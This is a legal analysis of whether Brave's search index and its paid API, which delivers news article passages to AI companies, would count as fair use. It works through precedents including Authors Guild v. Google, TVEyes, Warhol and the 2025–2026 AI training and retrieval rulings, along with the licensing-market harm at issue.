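Fair use is a defense, so Brave has to prove it. Courts apply the factors separately to each use of a work, and the first and fourth usually decide the outcome. Brave has strong precedents for storing full articles in its index, but the closest precedents on sending long passages to paying customers go against it.

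The second factor will matter least. Brave has argued that news articles are largely factual, and facts get less protection than fiction. But the Second Circuit dismissed a similar point in *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the decision that otherwise helps Brave most. The court wrote that nobody could seriously argue that others may freely copy and redistribute news reports because they are factual.

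A federal trial judge in Manhattan has to follow the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit. Decisions by other appeals courts, or by other trial judges in the same courthouse, carry weight only to the extent that the judge finds them persuasive.

| Decision | What the defendant did | Outcome on fair use | Binding in Manhattan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (2003) and *Perfect 10 v. Amazon.com* (2007) | Showed thumbnails in image search | Fair | No |
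| *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013) | Sold news excerpts to subscribers | Not fair | No |
| *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015) | Made scanned books searchable and showed snippets | Fair | Yes |
| *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018) | Sold searchable clips of television | Not fair | Yes |
| *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023) | Licensed a portrait based on a photograph | First factor against the defendant | Yes |
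| *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024) | Lent scanned books free of charge | Not fair | Yes |

### Storing articles so that software can find them

Google scanned more than 20 million library books, many of them still in copyright, without asking the authors. Anyone could search the full text for a word and see up to three snippets from a book, each an eighth of a page long. The Authors Guild and several writers sued, and the Second Circuit ruled for Google.

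Judge Pierre Leval reasoned that the search tool served a different purpose from the books themselves because it gave people information about them, such as which ones mention a particular term. Courts call a use with a new purpose like this "transformative". Google had to copy each book in full because a search of a partial copy would miss terms on the uncopied pages. The stored scans didn't replace sales, since the public couldn't read them.

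The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, had already reached similar results for pictures. In *Kelly*, a search engine showed thumbnails that were too small and coarse to replace a photographer's originals. In *Perfect 10*, the court accepted Google's thumbnails of a magazine's nude photographs, although the magazine sold small versions for mobile phones. It reasoned that a search engine turns an image into a pointer to where it can be found.

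Storing the Millbrook Courier's bridge story in Brave's index looks much like what Google did with books on the first, third and fourth fair use factors. A copy that stays in the index gives nobody a reason to cancel a subscription.

The comparison fits paywalled articles less well, because Google scanned books that libraries had bought, whereas Brave may hold subscriber-only articles that nobody paid for on its behalf. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, generally defends copying for analysis in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), which he filed in the litigation against OpenAI in support of neither side. But he accepts that lawful access may be relevant to market harm in some circumstances. A newspaper could argue on this basis that Brave should at least have paid for a subscription. A subscription would cost far less than a license, though, and the argument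 wouldn't apply to articles that the newspaper's server sends to everyone.

The newspapers can also argue that Brave stores their articles mainly to sell the text. But Brave would need the same copies even if it only ran its free search page, so a court could allow the index but forbid some of the sales.

### Delivering the text to customers

The facts of *Meltwater* are the closest to those of the API. Meltwater's software crawled news websites and sent paying subscribers, many of them public relations departments, excerpts of stories that matched their keywords. An excerpt normally included the headline, up to 300 characters from the start of the story and about 140 more around the keyword. The Associated Press sued over 33 articles, and Meltwater had taken between 4.5 and 61 percent of the text of each.

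Judge Denise Cote rejected Meltwater's argument that it was a search engine and compared it to a traditional clipping service, which sells customers the news they asked for. Meltwater's American subscribers clicked through to the full story less than once in a thousand times, so the excerpts clearly weren't leading readers to the articles. She also noted that AP earned money by licensing its stories to services like Meltwater, and that Meltwater's competitors paid for licenses.

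Brave says an ordinary snippet is at most 300 characters long. Judge Cote ruled against excerpts not much longer than that, so even Brave's shorter API products might not qualify as fair use if the Brave judge agrees with her. But the judge doesn't have to agree, since the parties in Cote's case settled before the Second Circuit could review her decision. Two years later, that court approved Google's snippets. Brave can argue that a short excerpt with a link is lawful whether a person or a chatbot requests it.

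The Second Circuit's decision in *TVEyes* will be harder for Brave to avoid. TVEyes recorded more than 1,400 television and radio channels around the clock and made them searchable by their captions. Businesses paid $500 a month to search for a term and watch clips of up to ten minutes, which they could also save and share. On appeal, Fox challenged the clips but not the text search, and the court ruled for Fox.

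The court called TVEyes's service "somewhat transformative" because it let people find a few relevant minutes in an enormous amount of television, but held that this wasn't enough to make it fair use. News segments are short, so ten-minute clips gave customers nearly everything they wanted from Fox, and TVEyes was earning money from content that Fox could have licensed.

Almost all of that reasoning applies to Brave. LLM Context selects the passages most relevant to a customer, so it can satisfy the customer even when it omits much of the article. Brave also charges for access and offers plans that include storage. The outcome shows that a court can treat search separately from delivery, since TVEyes could keep its search function, which Fox had not challenged.

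The defendant in *Hachette*, the Internet Archive, was more sympathetic than Brave. It is a nonprofit library that scanned printed books and lent the scans for free, normally to one reader at a time for each physical copy. Four publishers sued over 127 books. The Second Circuit held that lending a scan serves the same purpose as the book, and that making access more convenient didn't make the use transformative. The court agreed that the lending wasn't commercial, but the Archive still lost because free scans could replace the ebooks that publishers license to libraries.

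Under *Hachette*, Brave is unlikely to get far by pointing out that it makes articles easier for a language model to process.

Brave's best precedent also involved limits that the API lacks. Google permanently hid one snippet on every page and one whole page in every ten, and repeating a search brought up the same snippets. After several weeks of effort, the plaintiffs could assemble no more than 16 percent of a book, in scattered fragments, whereas the Times says it got nearly all of an article from the API. The Second Circuit relied on Google's limits when it decided that the snippets wouldn't replace the books.

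Google gave complete digital copies to the libraries that had lent it the books. The court allowed this because each library already owned the book and had promised to use the scan lawfully. An AI company that buys from Brave normally doesn't already have a copy of the Courier's article.

The third factor follows from the same decision. Frankfurt Kurnit, a New York law firm, reports that a Delaware court recently applied the Second Circuit's rule that this factor depends on how much of a work the defendant makes "accessible to a public". Under that rule, Brave can store a whole article but needs a good reason to send all of it to anybody.

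There is sometimes a good reason to copy a whole work. The U.S. Copyright Office's *ASTM v UpCodes Inc* summarizes a 2026 ruling in which the Third Circuit accepted the copying of complete technical standards. Those standards had been written into law, and people have to read all of a legal requirement to comply with it. A chatbot explaining why a bridge closed, by contrast, doesn't need the full text of a 1,200-word newspaper article.

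Brave might argue that nobody reads the passages, because the chatbot's user sees a newly written answer containing mostly facts, which copyright doesn't protect. Sag's description of the principle behind the search cases could support this argument. As Sag describes it, technical copying that doesn't communicate an author's original expression to a new audience is fair unless it significantly harms the market.

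That principle applies much better to Brave's index than to its delivery of article text. Brave sends readable passages to customers, which may store them, display them or let their models repeat them. A customer that does none of those things would have a respectable defense for its own copying. Brave would find it harder to rely on that defense, because it sells the same text to anybody who signs up and gives up control of it after sending it.

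### What *Warhol* changed

Before 2023, defendants often argued that a use was transformative because it gave the original a new meaning or message, and courts sometimes readily accepted this. The Supreme Court made the argument harder to win in *Warhol*. Andy Warhol had based a series of prints on a portrait of the musician Prince by the photographer Lynn Goldsmith. After Prince died, Condé Nast paid the Warhol Foundation $10,000 to license one of the prints for the cover of a tribute magazine, and Goldsmith received nothing.

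The Court held that the first factor favored Goldsmith. Her photograph and Warhol's print were both portraits that could illustrate a magazine story about Prince, so the foundation had licensed the print for substantially the same purpose as the original. When a commercial use shares the original's purpose, the user needs an independent justification for the copying, and the foundation had none. Because "the same copying may be fair when used for one purpose but not another," the Court considered only that license and didn't decide whether Warhol had been entitled to make the prints.

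This supports treating the stored copy separately from the sales, which protects Brave's index, but it also directs attention to what Brave sells and to whom. Publishers now license articles to AI companies so that chatbots can answer questions with them, and Brave sells these companies text from the same articles for the same purpose.

Brave can reply that no newspaper sells a search of the whole web. That difference justifies sending the customer a list of addresses and perhaps a short excerpt from each page. It doesn't obviously justify sending another thousand words, which the customer could get from the publisher once it had the address.

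The Second Circuit has applied *Warhol* strictly. In *Romanova v. Amilus* (2025), it ruled against a subscription website that had republished a photograph without a justification for using that particular photograph. *TVEyes* predates *Warhol*, and a service that was only "somewhat transformative" in 2018 would probably do worse on the first factor now.

### What the training rulings add

In 2025, judges began deciding whether AI companies can train models on copyrighted work. These rulings are more relevant to the newspapers' attempt to hold Brave responsible for its customers' training than to the sales themselves, because delivering text is a different use from training.

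In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco found that training language models on books was fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup approved both the training and Anthropic's scanning of printed books it had bought. He ruled that fair use did not cover the pirated copies Anthropic had downloaded and kept in a permanent library, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. Two days after Alsup's ruling, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had brought too little evidence of market harm, but he warned that plaintiffs with better evidence would often win.

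Both judges stressed that the models were not giving users copies of the books. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* didn't allege that Claude had given anyone an infringing copy, and Meta's model could reproduce no more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books. Brave can't make the same argument about its API if the Times's test is accurate. Sag still relied on both decisions in October 2026, but he also argues that courts should judge a model by its outputs under realistic conditions. If the judge accepted that, Brave could ask how often real customers receive nearly complete articles.

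Judge Alsup's treatment of the pirated library is also a warning for Brave, because he didn't let a lawful later use excuse every earlier copy. The comparison is limited because a newspaper's server sends its article to Brave's crawler, whereas the pirate libraries had no right to distribute the books.

By contrast, the court rejected fair use in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, which also concerned a search tool. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a judicial opinion. ROSS Intelligence was building a competitor that answered lawyers' questions with passages from uncopyrighted opinions and never showed them the headnotes. It trained its software on about 25,000 memos, whose writers had used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the legal questions in them.

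Judge Bibas (2025), in *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc*, revised his 2023 opinion and ruled that ROSS had infringed 2,243 headnotes. He found that the second and third fair use factors favored ROSS but that the first and fourth outweighed them, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. The Third Circuit affirmed on September 29, 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS had advertised its service against Westlaw, its executives hoped it would replace Westlaw, and some law firms switched.

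ROSS lost even though it didn't show customers any of the copied text, so a company that sells the text seems to have a weaker fair use defense. But ROSS set out to take Westlaw's customers, and Brave doesn't publish a newspaper, so the newspapers would have to argue that Brave competes with them as a supplier of text to AI companies. News Corp made that argument about its own licensing programs.

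Commentators split over the appeal decision in line with their usual positions on copyright. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, Madigan (2026) expects trouble for AI companies. Dave Hansen called the decision a disservice to fair use in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), published by Authors Alliance, which speaks for authors who favor wide access to their work. The court itself stressed that the case did not involve generative AI. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, however, lawyers expected others to test its reasoning in pending AI suits almost at once.

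### Retrieval in the courts

No court appears to have decided whether retrieving news articles for a chatbot is fair use. The first ruling may come in the newspapers' suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, in the same Manhattan court. On September 4, 2026, the two companies and five groups of news publishers asked Judge Sidney Stein to rule without a trial. Rijo puts the number of works in dispute at more than 10.8 million.

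OpenAI and Microsoft say that their models learn from articles instead of reproducing them. In a 76-page reply of October 23, the publishers challenged training and grounding together. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), their main argument was that OpenAI copies articles for the same purpose that newspapers publish them, to deliver news to readers. The publishers also argued that the copying was unjustified because the companies' own experts admitted that the models didn't need news articles to generalize.

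That argument about need works better against training than against Brave. A model can learn English grammar from other text, but it needs a recent source to explain why the Ash Street bridge closed yesterday. The newspapers would have to argue that the chatbot's owner should license the article or learn the facts from a source that permits copying.

The case has attracted an unusual number of briefs from people and groups who aren't parties to it. Judge Stein approved the filing of 56, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. The News/Media Alliance, a trade association of publishers, supports the newspapers. OpenAI published excerpts from 20 briefs on its side, including those of the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Public Knowledge, two groups that campaign for users' rights online. Its selection left out briefs for the publishers, as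 Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. The Justice Department also backs OpenAI and told the judge that training on copyrighted texts shouldn't expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*.

Most of this support for fair use concerns AI training. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, argued that developers copy works to analyze them, not so that anyone can consume or distribute them. Brave could make that argument about its index but would have trouble making it about a product that distributes page text.

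*Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026) describes a proposed brief of October 29 from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The brief supports neither side. Wikimedia argues that training ChatGPT's models was likely fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely was not. It also argues that merely copying a page from a website shouldn't count as a "use" under copyright law.

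If the Brave judge accepted all of that, crawling the Courier's website would be lawful, but reproducing its paragraphs in a chatbot's answer probably wouldn't be. Brave could still defend itself, since it supplies the text and another company's model writes the answer. Wikimedia also has an interest in retrieval, because it wants chatbots to credit Wikipedia and respect its open license. But unlike the newspapers and OpenAI, it has no damages to win or pay.

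The US Copyright Office had made a similar distinction in May 2025, in a pre-publication version of its report on generative AI training. It considered retrieval less likely to be transformative when a system uses it to produce summaries or shortened versions of works such as news articles, rather than hyperlinks. Brave's replies contain both the text and the link, so the Office's reasoning would favor the newspapers on the text. Courts don't have to follow the Office. Its view may also carry less political weight now, since President Trump dismissed its director the day after the report came out and the Justice Department has since sided with OpenAI on training.

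Two of the companies that the newspapers name as Brave's customers are defending against similar claims in Manhattan. One is Cohere, which a group of publishers sued in February 2025 over its training and its use of retrieved articles. That November, Judge Colleen McMahon refused to dismiss the publishers' claim that Cohere's article summaries infringe. The two sides were still exchanging evidence in June 2026, when a magistrate judge ordered the publishers to hand over their newsrooms' policies on using AI, according to Law360's *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies*.

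A suit against Perplexity by News Corp's companies survived a motion to dismiss in August 2025, as The New York Times noted when it filed its own suit against Perplexity four months later. The Times divided its claims into an input stage, in which Perplexity copies articles into an index and feeds them to a model, and an output stage, in which its products return similar text. Text that Brave delivers to a customer is both output from Brave's service and input to someone else's model, so a ruling in the Perplexity case might approve one stage, reject the other and still leave Brave's position uncertain.

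Judge Stein's decision won't bind the judge in the Brave cases either, but it will probably influence them. Whoever loses is likely to appeal to the Second Circuit, whose ruling would be binding.

### Whether a lost license fee counts as harm

The fourth factor concerns the harm the defendant's conduct would cause if it became widespread. Legal Reader reports that the Times accuses Perplexity of taking its subscription, advertising, licensing and affiliate revenue. Licensing revenue matters most in Brave's case.

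Licenses to AI companies are now valuable. In July 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon would pay the Times $20 million to $25 million a year. The deal lets Amazon show summaries and short excerpts in products such as Alexa and train its models on Times articles. In May 2024 the Journal, which News Corp owns, reported that News Corp's five-year agreement with OpenAI could be worth more than $250 million, including credits for OpenAI's products. That averages about $50 million a year.

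A chatbot company that ran 100 million searches a year on Brave would pay $500,000 at the list price and get results from the whole index. That is one-fortieth of the lower estimate for Amazon's annual payment. The products differ, because Amazon also gets permission to train, a steady supply of articles and protection from a lawsuit. But an AI company that mainly wants current news in its answers has an obvious reason to prefer Brave.

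Brave can also use these figures. Both deals came after it opened the API in May 2023, so cheap access to news hasn't prevented AI companies from buying licenses. Amazon's payment of up to $25 million is also less than 1 percent of the Times's annual revenue. The newspapers would have a better case if they could show that a particular company broke off talks or paid less because it could buy from Brave, but no such example is public. Brave may still lose, because in *Hachette* the Second Circuit put the burden on the defendant and accepted the common-sense inference that free copies compete with paid ones.

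Brave's more basic objection is that counting lost license fees is circular. Brave owed the Courier a fee only if its use was unfair, which is the question before the court. If a lost fee were enough to show market harm, every copier would harm the market, since the owner could always have asked for money.

The Second Circuit addressed this circularity objection in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994). A scientist at the oil company had photocopied eight articles from a research journal for his files, and publishers complained that Texaco should have paid. The court agreed that it couldn't count every possible lost fee, only those in markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". It found such a market because companies could already pay for photocopying through a central clearinghouse. The court added that the reasoning would be circular only if the possibility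 of payment decided the whole case.

Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented in *Texaco*, partly because he doubted that a workable market existed. Twenty-four years later he wrote the opinion in *TVEyes*, which counted Fox's lost licensing revenue against the defendant.

Owners can't use this rule to charge for every use. In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), a publisher had reproduced Grateful Dead concert posters at a small size in a history of the band. The Second Circuit found the use transformative and held that the owner couldn't claim lost fees from a transformative market, even though others paid for such licenses. In the Google case, it also refused to let authors claim a market for information about their books. The Courier therefore can't demand a fee when Brave tells a chatbot that its story mentions the Ash Street bridge, but it has a much better claim to one when Brave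 delivers the story's paragraphs.

Courts have disagreed on whether the same reasoning covers training. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost fees for training licenses, but Judge Bibas recognized a potential market for training data, Mondaq reports. ROSS argued on appeal that no such market existed because nobody else had used headnotes to train AI. Thomson Reuters replied that ROSS had paid a third party for material after failing to get a license, according to Sterne Kessler, a law firm that followed the argument.

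Sag agrees with the California judges. He argues that owners can't control markets for transformative uses, and that agreements made to gain access or avoid a lawsuit don't prove that a wider market exists. This is a reasonable caution about the Amazon and OpenAI deals. Amazon signed while the Times was suing OpenAI, and may have paid partly to avoid being sued itself. But Amazon also paid for access to current articles, which is part of what Brave sells, so that portion of the price is relevant to Brave even if the rest isn't.

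The timing of Brave's copying may also matter. When Brave launched the API, AI companies had hardly begun to license news, and a publisher would have struggled to show an established licensing market. By 2026, several large publishers were earning tens of millions of dollars a year from licensing. Under *Texaco*, delivering the same text could therefore be harder to defend now than three years ago.

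Sag also argues that licensing content across the whole internet is impossible. Brave could not negotiate with the owners of 40 billion pages, but it could pay the Times without doing so and send only short excerpts from everybody else. The objection is stronger for a paper like the Courier, which is too small to interest Amazon. The publishers in *Texaco* had a clearinghouse that collected fees for thousands of journals. Until news publishers have a comparable clearinghouse, Brave can fairly say that it has no practical way to pay most of the people whose pages it sells.
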